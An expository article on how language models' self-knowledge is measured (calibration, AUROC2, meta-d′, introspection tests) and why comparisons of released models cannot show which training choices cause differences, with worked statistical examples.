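# Which training choices cause differences in language models' self-knowledge, and how experiments can show it

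## What self-knowledge is, how it is measured and how a model is trained

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Self-knowledge, which much of the literature calls metacognition, is how accurately a model's reports or choices reflect its own knowledge, answers or internal states. A model has some self-knowledge if it expresses more doubt about the answers it gets wrong than about the ones it gets right. Models differ a good deal in self-knowledge, which matters to anyone who has to decide which answers to check. Researchers would like to trace these differences to particular training decisions, such as the size of the model, the text it was trained on or the way its developer turned it into an assistant, but this has proved hard even where the differences are large and easy to measure.

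Two Google models illustrate the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, lets a model decline to answer. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it answered 53% of the questions correctly, about the same as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. But its hallucination rate was 50%, down from Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. So out of every 100 questions, each model failed to answer about 47 correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to about 41 of those, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23 or 24.

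The share of right answers did not fall, so the extra refusals must mostly have replaced wrong answers, unless the new model also knew enough additional facts to offset the right answers it lost by refusing. Refusing selectively in this way requires some signal of when it does not know the answer. But Gemini 3 Pro may have had the same signal and guessed anyway, and nobody outside Google can tell which training choice made the difference. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google did not disclose the parameter count, architecture details or training methods, and that the new model's documentation refers readers to the old model's.

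The hallucination rate alone is also a poor measure of self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists a small model, LFM3-1.7B, as having the third-lowest rate, at 8%, after two versions of Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but is not among those three.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

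The most familiar kind of self-knowledge is confidence in an answer. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) thousands of sentences and asked them to judge whether each was positive or negative in tone and, in the same prompt, to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Researchers can instead compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, as Cacioli does in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). The two measures can disagree, so it matters which one a study used.

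A model may have a good signal of doubt but not use it when making a decision. Servajean and Servajean tested whether models use this signal by adding a warning to the prompt that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models became less likely to give the risky answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task. The models' ability to tell the two classes of sentence apart showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons between risk conditions. This is consistent with doubtful answers switching first, since switching answers at random would have made the models worse at telling the classes apart.

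To test whether a model can predict its own answers, an experimenter asks it which of two options it would choose if faced with a certain question, then puts the question itself in a fresh conversation. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's choice, even if that choice is the wrong answer to the question. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) credit Christopher Ackerman with showing that models can sometimes anticipate their answers and use that information. They also describe experiments by Huff and Ulakçı in which GPT models largely failed to predict their own later performance on a memory task.

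Some experiments test whether a model can detect its own internal states, rather than what it knows about its answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses concept injection, which means adding a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal activity and asking whether the model notices anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Because training text is full of people describing their inner lives, a model can produce plausible descriptions of internal states without detecting any. Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must run inside the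 model, not through text the model has already written and could read back. Finally, the model must have registered the state in some form before putting it into words, though the experiments give only indirect evidence about this condition.

A model can have one of these abilities without another. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's internal activity contained usable information about a task's difficulty, but this information had little effect on the model's behaviour. A training choice might therefore improve one kind of self-knowledge without changing another, and extending a result about confidence ratings to concept injection requires further evidence.

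### The measures, worked on small numbers

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns the same confidence to every answer, and Model B uses two confidence levels.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers at that level | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| B | 95% | 50 | 40 |
| B | 55% | 50 | 20 |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Model A has a single group with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its error is 0. Model B's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 points in both groups, so its error is 0.15.

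Model A is perfect by this measure, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Keeping only Model B's more confident answers raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Cacioli uses a similar pair to argue that calibration error can favor the wrong model. Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean give the example of a hypothetical respondent who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one.

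Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Model B has it and Model A does not. The standard measure is the area under the type-2 ROC curve (AUROC2). The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. A type-2 task is to detect whether one's own answer is correct, while a type-1 task asks about the world. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model B's 60 correct and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 such pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them and the two tie in 1,000, so the area is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71. For Model A every pair is a tie, so the area is 0.5, the same as for random ratings.

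Another way to put the question is to ask how much of one's uncertainty about an answer disappears on seeing the confidence. Normalised metacognitive information expresses this as

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

The denominator is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before we know the model's confidence. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At 60% accuracy, the denominator is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971. Model B gets 80% of its confident answers right, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. It gets 40% of its other answers right, which leaves 0.971 bits, the same as before. The average of the two is 0.846, so knowing the confidence removes 0.125 bits. The measure is therefore 0.125 / 0.971 = 0.13 for Model B and 0 for Model A.

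Real models with broadly similar accuracy can differ more than one might guess in how informative their confidence is. Cacioli put 5,000 trivia questions to four open models. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 58% correctly and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 63%, but the Llama model's confidence was more informative. Its AUROC2 was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for Gemma, and its normalised information was 0.26, compared with 0.15. The Llama model also had higher normalised information on a second set of questions.

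Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because a respondent who finds a task easy has more evidence to base a confidence rating on. Psychologists account for this with signal detection theory, which measures ability on a two-way choice by d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A model that labels 84 of 100 positive sentences as positive, and also 16 of 100 negative ones, has d′ = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would produce the model's confidence ratings. If those ratings are only as informative as an ideal observer's at a d′ of 1.4, then meta-d′/d′ is 1.4/2 = 0.7, which means the ratings reflect only part of the information behind the model's choices.

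Servajean and Servajean found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 across three models and three tasks. AUROC2 rose and fell largely with d′ (the rank correlation was 0.9), and when DeepSeek on one task was compared with Mistral on another, the two measures gave opposite rankings. This is a good reason to distrust AUROC2 where models differ much in ability. But the ratio applies to fewer tasks, because it assumes two possible answers, and Cacioli rejects it for open questions.

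Tests of whether a model detects its internal states score it by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, and do not use its confidence. A model that reports an injected concept in 20 of 100 trials with an injection and in 2 of 100 control trials without one scores 18 percentage points. A model that reports concepts more readily, in 60 of the injection trials and 55 of the controls, scores only 5 points, although it made three times as many reports in the injection trials.

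### How a model is made

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "training recipe" for everything controllable in making a model, including its architecture, data, training procedure and random seeds. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one point in training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial values of the weights and the order of the data. The sequence of training stages varies between developers, but the following is typical.

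Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. It adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so pretraining pushes the model directly towards calibration, at least for single tokens. The developer chooses the architecture, the number of parameters, the sources of text and their proportions, the length of training and the learning rate. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave as an assistant.

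The training that then turns the base model into an assistant is called alignment training, or post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer decides who or what writes the examples, how many there are and which subjects they cover. The model's self-knowledge may depend on whether any of the examples include "I don't know" and whether they contain facts that the base model never learned, since imitating those could teach the model to bluff.

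Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training item is a question with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and a single setting controls how close the model stays to that copy. Other methods first train a separate reward model to imitate the judges, then train the language model to score highly on it. Either way, someone has to choose the judges, the pairs and how strongly to train. If the judges prefer assured answers to hesitant ones, training encourages the model to sound assured.

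In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. The developer chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and how long to train. The scoring rule matters for self-knowledge because it determines when guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the model learns always to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point and admitting ignorance still earns 0, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the related argument that models will keep learning to guess as long as public leaderboards score by accuracy alone. A change of this kind to the scoring rule would fit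 the Gemini case well, but there is no evidence that Google made one.

Finally, the developer packages the model for release. This includes writing standing instructions that precede every conversation, and setting how randomly the model chooses each token and how long it may reason before answering. The developer may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or add search tools and filters, which can change what a user sees without further training.

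Researchers mostly don't know which of these choices shape self-knowledge, or by how much. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that larger models are generally associated with better metacognition in existing studies. They add that this evidence comes from a limited number of models tested on largely unrelated tasks, and that the models either have fewer than 9 billion parameters or are proprietary and of undisclosed size. However, in one study they cover, by Sha and colleagues, the smallest reasoning models in some families had higher metacognitive sensitivity than the larger ones, but only on digit-manipulation tasks.

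Less is known about the effect of alignment training. Liu and colleagues call its impact "not yet well-established" and base their discussion on two sources. They cite Lindsey's observation that performance on introspective tasks is sensitive to alignment training. Some older Claude models are reluctant to take part, and variants that share the same base model but are trained against refusals do better. They also cite an early version of Cacioli's paper, which reports a slightly lower meta-d′/d′ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct than for its base model. Cacioli has since abandoned that ratio as unsuitable for open questions and replaced it with normalised information. On this measure, the base model scores higher on one set of questions (0.30 against 0.26) and slightly lower on the other.

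### Training effects, and the share of a gap

To say that a training choice causes something is to compare two versions of the same recipe. König and colleagues define the effect of a change a on an outcome y as

E[y(a) | recipe] − E[y(no change) | recipe],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, everything else in the recipe staying as it was. For self-knowledge, y might be AUROC2 and a the addition of examples that admit ignorance. The E stands for an average because training has a random element. Strictly, the seeds belong to the recipe, but an effect that shows up under one seed only is of little interest, and experimenters who can afford it run several and average. Suppose that three runs with the new examples reach 0.78, 0.80 and 0.79, and three without them reach 0.74, 0.77 and 0.74. The estimated effect is 0.79 − 0.75 = 0.04. With one run of each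 sort, the experimenter might have got anything from 0.01 to 0.06.

The condition "given the recipe" also matters, because the same examples might have no effect on a model ten times larger, or on one whose later reinforcement learning rewards guessing.

When nobody has run the experiment, researchers can still compare models that differ in the training choice of interest, but any association they find may come from a confounder, which is something that influences both the training choice and the outcome. König and colleagues give the example of calendar time for benchmark scores. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to benchmark tasks, so researchers may attribute an improvement to the architecture when the data caused it. They could make the same mistake about self-knowledge if developers who adopt a new preference method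 also begin to penalise wrong guesses in the same year.

How much a training choice contributes to the gap between two particular models is a different and harder question than what the choice does, because the answer also depends on what else differs between the models. For example, the better of two models might differ from the worse only in having a penalty for wrong guesses and a richer set of pretraining texts. AUROC2 might be 0.70 with neither change, 0.72 with the penalty alone, 0.72 with the texts alone and 0.80 with both. Adding the penalty to the worse model would then raise AUROC2 by 0.02, a fifth of the 0.10 gap, while removing it from the better model would lower AUROC2 by 0.08, four fifths of the gap. Both figures are real effects of the penalty, but with different pretraining texts. One can average them and credit each change with half the gap, but this is a convention for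 dividing the credit that the experiment doesn't determine.

To work out how much of the difference between two models each training choice caused, a researcher therefore also needs the two intermediate models, which a developer would rarely release, and a complete list of the differences in training. The public has neither for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is easier to study what one choice does, because a researcher can take an open model, change one thing and train it again.

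## Why comparing released models does not reveal the cause

Most researchers who study self-knowledge don't train models. They test models that developers have already released, rank them, and look for something in their training that could explain the ranking. This costs little, and outsiders have no other way to study the largest models. But released models differ in many ways at once, so several explanations usually fit the same ranking.

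### Two games that test self-knowledge

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models from six providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The tests are games in which a model does better if it acts on what it knows about itself. They do not ask a model how confident it is, because a model can learn from human writing how confident people tend to sound about a given kind of question. Each model first took a baseline test of graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form, for four question sets in total.

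In the Delegate Game, the model receives a record of 50 earlier questions, including which ones a fictitious teammate got right. For each new question, it can then either answer or leave it to the teammate, with the goal of getting the most correct answers for the team. A model with accurate self-knowledge should answer the questions it got right in the baseline test and delegate the ones it got wrong.

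A model could also do fairly well by handing over questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore reports partial correlations between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, which remove the part of the correlation that variables such as a question's subject, length and human-rated difficulty can account for. The highest was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models had a clear positive correlation on all four question sets. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman could replace correctness with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers in the baseline test. These correlations were stronger, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

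Ackerman concludes that newer models are better at this. However, the analysis orders the models by overall capability, and the correlations rise with capability, though the trend falls just short of significance on one question set. Newer models are mostly more capable, so the trend could come from either newness or capability. The ability was also of little practical use, since only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

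The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test along with a message, sometimes untrue, that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It does not see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Since models often change their answers when the wording around a question changes, Ackerman also ran a neutral version with a message that the earlier response had been lost. The score is

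(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have.

A model could also score well without any idea of its earlier answer, by choosing at random, picking an option it considers implausible or behaving more erratically. If it chose at random, its accuracy would be at chance on the questions it originally got wrong. If it picked implausible options, it would not favour the option it ranked second in the baseline test, and more erratic behaviour would raise its entropy above baseline. Ackerman checked ten models for all three behaviours, using the multiple-choice questions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question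 sets. In the paper, Ackerman infers that particular kinds of post-training "may have a role" in self-knowledge. In slides for a 2026 conference, Ackerman makes the stronger claim that post-training "appears to play a key role".

### What else the OpenAI models have in common

This is a reasonable guess. GPT-4o Mini, the small, cheap version of GPT-4o, passed where Grok 3 failed, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the three models share more than alignment training. OpenAI made all of them, probably with overlapping pretraining text and related architectures, and has not disclosed their sizes or data. Any of these factors could explain why they passed and the others failed. Counted by developer, one company out of six passed, and OpenAI differs from the other five in many ways.

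The gap is also narrower than a list of passes and failures suggests. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its thinking mode off) passed everything on both question sets except the entropy check. Ackerman concedes that higher entropy does not rule out self-prediction, because the game's odd prompt may confuse some models. The difference between OpenAI's models and these three is therefore how far their probabilities spread out under an unusual prompt, which could vary for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Most of the Claude models, and GPT-5, are missing from the comparison because they do not return token probabilities, so nobody knows whether they would have passed.

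The Delegate Game would have led to a different conclusion about the same company. OpenAI's models were heavily biased towards answering questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all, and some models in the study rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman suspects that alignment training caused this bias. If so, the same training would seem to improve self-knowledge in one game and worsen it in the other. Ackerman also notes that models from several families had some success at delegating, so post-training is probably not the only cause.

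### A larger sample

Comparing more models makes the differences easier to measure but does not reveal their cause. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions, requesting an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for each. Cacioli counts eight model families, but the paper lists seven. The questions come from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, with 250 from each of six subject areas.

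The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in some areas than in others. Averaged over the models, AUROC2 was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects, such as law and medicine, compared with 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. The models answered 83% of the applied questions correctly, their lowest accuracy in any area, so the higher AUROC2 is not due to easier questions. Cacioli suggests that a fact a model has learned may leave a clearer internal trace than a chain of plausible steps leading to a wrong result, but did not test this.

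The differences between families are larger.

| Family | Models | Mean AUROC2 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582 | 0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498 | 0.771 |

The spread among OpenAI's models is about as large as the gap between the best and worst model families. Its open-weight model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793, while GPT-5.4 scored only 0.649. Researchers evidently can't attribute these scores to "OpenAI's training" as a whole, nor can they conclude from the family scores that Anthropic trains for self-knowledge and that Google neglected it in Gemma. An earlier version of the paper concluded from OpenAI's models that "training recipe dominates scale", because GPT-oss-20B seemed to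 do far better than the six-times-larger GPT-oss-120B. Cacioli has withdrawn that conclusion. In 980 of the larger model's 1,500 responses, the program that extracted the confidence ratings had found none and filled in 50, which made the model's confidence look almost uninformative.

Two models can also improve on the same measure for different reasons. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC2 rose from 0.565 to 0.771. Cacioli found that the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. It was almost as confident as before about the ones it still got wrong, so it had mostly stopped making these mistakes and had hardly become better at noticing them. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, AUROC2 rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer model fixed only 35% of the confident errors, but its average confidence in the remaining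 ones fell from 89 to 81. These comparisons narrow the search for the training choices responsible without identifying them. For Gemma, the search should probably start with whatever taught the model more facts, and for Opus, with whatever changed its confidence ratings.

Finer differences, such as how a model's self-knowledge varies by subject area, may not need a causal explanation. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into two halves, the models' overall scores on the two halves correlated strongly (0.87), but each model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the six areas correlated only weakly (typically 0.16). A researcher who tried to trace one model's poor self-knowledge in the humanities, for example, to its training data would mostly be explaining noise.

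Cacioli ran the models in March and April 2026, so the newest ones tested are Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rates cover later models, such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but these rates depend on both a model's self-knowledge and its willingness to guess.

### What a fair comparison would require

Statisticians call the missing condition exchangeability. Suppose some developers penalise wrong guesses during reinforcement learning and others do not. Comparing their models gives the effect of the penalty only if the two groups would have had the same self-knowledge, on average, had neither used it, and likewise had both used it. In the notation of König and colleagues,

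Y(a) ⊥ A for every a,

where A is the training choice a model actually received, Y(a) is the score it would have had under choice a, and ⊥ means that the two are statistically independent. An experimenter can bring this about by deciding at random which training runs get the penalty. With released models the developers decide, and they have reasons. A company that worries enough about bluffing to penalise it has probably also cleaned its data and hired people to write examples of admitting ignorance. No test on the models themselves can establish exchangeability, because nobody ever observes how a model would have scored under the training it did not get.

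Released models that differ in alignment method tend to differ in size and pretraining data too, because all three depend on when the model was released and who developed it. Size and pretraining data also affect self-knowledge. If newer models are trained on data that improve self-knowledge, for example, models with a newer alignment method will tend to have better self-knowledge even if the method has no effect.

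A researcher can block such a route by comparing only models that match at some point along it, such as models with the same pretraining data. This requires knowing what the data were. König and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even parameter counts secret, and that descriptions of the pretraining data are often missing for open-weight models too. Comparing only models from the same developer and date would also block the route, but it leaves very few models, and those may all have had the same alignment training.

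Training data related to the evaluation tasks deserves particular suspicion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge about evaluation tasks when training a model. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes models hard to compare. On MMLU, newer models seem to be more accurate than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. To adjust for differences in preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the models further on task-relevant data before testing them. Old and new models then followed the same trend, and abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models mostly no longer seemed sudden.

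That work measured accuracy, but measures of self-knowledge are probably open to the same distortion. A developer who trains a model on thousands of questions, each followed by a confidence rating from 0 to 100, has prepared it for the exact format Cacioli used. The equivalent remedy would be to give every model the same short training in rating its confidence before comparing them. This requires models that researchers can train further, which excludes many frontier models. As König and colleagues point out about the original method, it also changes the question from what the models can do to how readily they adapt to the task. For self-knowledge, it might even erase the differences in alignment training that the researcher set out to explain.

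Developers also choose which models to release, and this choice alone can create an association between a training choice and self-knowledge. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many variants privately and publish the best score. Suppose a developer has a new training method that makes every model accurate but has no effect on calibration. Models trained without it are all inaccurate, and half the models in each group are well calibrated. The developer releases any model that is either accurate or well calibrated, so it releases every model trained with the method but only the well-calibrated ones trained without it. An outsider would find good calibration in 50% of the released models that used the method and 100% of those that did not, and might conclude that the method harms calibration.

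Even a real effect may differ between model families. In Cacioli's data, GPT-5.4 scored 0.07 higher than GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, but Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than its 80-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one (0.621 versus 0.637). These models differ in more than size, so neither gap isolates the effect of size. But if that effect does differ between families, an average across them may be wrong for every family.

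König and colleagues sort such threats into four kinds of validity. Applied to self-knowledge, they look like this.

| Validity | What it requires | How a comparison of released models can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The estimate is reliable given the sample | There are few well-documented models, and many are closely related |
| Internal | The association reflects a causal effect | Release date, developer or undisclosed data influenced both the training choice and the score |
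| External | The effect holds for the recipe of interest | The average over families does not apply to the family in question |
| Construct | The study changes and measures what it is meant to | A model delegates rarely out of habit, and the test counts this as poor self-knowledge |

König and colleagues consider internal validity the main weakness of observational studies.

### A worked example

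Suppose a model scores 0.70 on self-knowledge if it was trained on a certain kind of data and 0.50 if it wasn't, regardless of its size. There are ten large models and ten small ones. Larger models tend to come from richer companies, which can afford the data, so eight of the large models were trained on it but only two of the small ones were.

| | With the data | Without the data | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
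| Large models | 8 models at 0.70 | 2 models at 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Small models | 2 models at 0.70 | 8 models at 0.50 | 0.54 |

The large models score 0.12 higher overall. Someone who knows only the sizes and scores will conclude that scale improves self-knowledge, and collecting a thousand models in the same proportions would only make this conclusion look more certain. But if we also know which models had the data, we can compare large and small models within each column, where their scores are equal.

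The size of a false gap follows a simple rule when the ingredient adds the same amount everywhere:

gap = effect of the ingredient × difference in how common it is.

Here that is 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate how large an effect a hidden ingredient would need to explain an observed gap. Anthropic's models lead Gemma's by 0.20 in Cacioli's data. If all of Anthropic's models had some ingredient and none of Gemma's did, the ingredient would need an effect of 0.20. The jump between two Gemma generations was about that large, so we can't dismiss such an ingredient as implausible.

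Now suppose that all ten large models have the data and no small one does. The gap grows to 0.20, and we can no longer compare large and small models with the same data. König and colleagues call the missing condition positivity. It requires every training choice of interest to occur in the sample and, when a researcher adjusts for other features, to occur alongside each combination of them. This is a serious restriction for released models, because developers tend to apply a new technique to their whole range at once.

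### Models of one lineage

In the example, the 20 models also count as 20 independent pieces of evidence, but real models are rarely independent. Several may descend from the same base model, and developers reuse data, code and staff from one release to the next. Cacioli found that models' strengths and weaknesses across the subject areas had an average correlation of 0.41 within families and 0.09 between families, although Anthropic's was the only family whose models clearly resembled each other when families were considered individually.

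Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such resemblance costs. If n models come in families of m, and the scores of two models in the same family correlate at r, the models provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

unrelated ones. Thirty models in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth 30/3.4, or about nine. The formula applies when everyone in a family has had the same version of the training choice under study, as happens when a whole company adopts one alignment method. At a correlation of 1 there would be only six pieces of evidence, one for each family. A significance test that counts thirty will find patterns too easily.

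Linguists face the same difficulty because related languages inherit shared features. One remedy is to give each language family its own average in the analysis. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that this is not enough, because it treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and Greek, which are both Indo-European. Researchers increasingly include the whole family tree in the statistical model, so that close relatives count as more alike than distant ones.

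The family tree of language models is often secret, but researchers may be able to estimate it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that borrows from genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the model's variant of that gene. Models that often continue prompts in the same way count as close relatives. A study of self-knowledge could use these estimates of relatedness to weight its models. Ackerman's trends and Cacioli's family averages are not corrected in this way.

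A tree may also be the wrong way to represent how models are related. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1 model, so it has ancestors in two families. Such training violates another assumption that König and colleagues list, that training one model does not affect the results of another. If one developer teaches a model to admit ignorance and a second developer trains another model on its answers, the second model may acquire the habit even though nobody chose to include it in that model's training.

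### What regression can and cannot do

When several features vary at once, researchers usually turn to regression, which estimates how the outcome changes with each feature while holding the others in the equation fixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this on an unusually large scale, with 809 models. Their equation has the form

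score = constant + b × log(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

where training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, and the score is a transformed result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the worked example above, a regression on both size and data would get the right answer, with a coefficient of 0 for size and 0.20 for data. A regression on size alone would give size the whole 0.12. The method can adjust for whatever the researcher has recorded, and for nothing else.

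Mertens and colleagues' equation includes a developer effect, which accounts for everything a company does consistently. This helps, but much of what matters varies between models from the same company. After allowing for compute, period and developer, they found that a model at the 90th percentile among the major developers' models was still 41 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as one at the 10th. The period and developer effects would not remove a confounder that changes from one model to the next, such as the data mix.

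Regression studies often report how much of the variation each feature "explains". This share depends on which models are in the sample, so it does not measure the feature's importance as a cause, although readers easily mistake it for that. A feature that barely varies in a sample cannot explain much of the variation there, however strong its effect. Compute explained 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among those of ten major developers. By a different calculation, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. These figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different samples and calculations.

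Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, address the question of scale versus training more directly. In their task, a model has to find out which one of four buttons usually shows red. It chooses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, sees red or green, and then gives its answer. They tried to predict the success rates of 19 open models from three features: size, architecture (dense, or a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token) and what they call the training regime.

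| Features in the regression | Share of variation in success explained |
|---|---|
| Size | 9% |
| Architecture | 42% |
| Training regime | 86% |
| Training regime and size | 89% |
| Training regime and architecture | 91% |
| All three | 91% |

Guiomar and colleagues conclude that training regime, not scale, is the dominant predictor, which is correct for prediction in this sample. But the shares of variation that the three features explain separately add up to 137%, so they cannot be parts of one whole. Architecture explains 42% on its own but adds only 4 points once the regression includes training regime, because the two features overlap in these models. About 37 points of the variation could be attributed to either feature, and the regression cannot determine which.

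The regime also partly reflects how much a model could write before answering, not only how it was trained. Guiomar and colleagues divide the models into those trained for extended reasoning, those that write up to 500 tokens of reasoning unprompted, and a "base" group limited to a single-token reply. Many models in the last group are instruction-tuned, so they are not base models in the usual sense. When Guiomar and colleagues gave eight models more reasoning effort without changing their training, the losses from drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence fell by 10.9 percentage points.

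Finally, the outcome measured is success at a task, not self-knowledge. A model can be good at finding the button and still be unable to estimate how likely it is to be right. To use this design to study self-knowledge, a researcher would need a measure such as AUROC2 for each model on the same questions, with the same limit on reasoning, and models of several sizes within each kind of training.

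The result might also change with the sample. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar regression for 41 open models on a task that requires tracking what a person in a story wrongly believes. Size, the amount of training data and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variation. Only size had a clear effect, with accuracy rising about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Someone who read only that study would conclude that scale matters and alignment training doesn't, the reverse of what they would conclude from Guiomar and colleagues.

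Adding more features to the equation does not always help. With 19 models, the equation can include only a few before the estimates become meaningless. Adjusting for some features also removes part of the effect under study. For example, larger models tend to know more, which may change how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Holding accuracy fixed removes any effect of size that works through accuracy. This makes sense for testing whether size improves self-knowledge in some other way, but not for measuring its total effect.

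### What observational studies are good for

Comparisons of released models are still useful. They cost a tiny fraction of what a training run costs, and they cover models that no university could train. A controlled experiment on a model with a billion parameters avoids most of the problems above, but its result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. A comparison of released models can at least show whether the same pattern exists in frontier models.

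Comparisons of released models can also refute sweeping claims, which takes much less evidence than establishing a cause. One well-measured pair in which the smaller model has better self-knowledge would refute the claim that larger models always do better. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-oss-20B may be such a pair on Cacioli's test, although OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.4. The Gemma 4 result also counts against the idea that a big improvement in AUROC2 needs a much bigger model, since the number of parameters in the name rose only from 27 to 31 billion.

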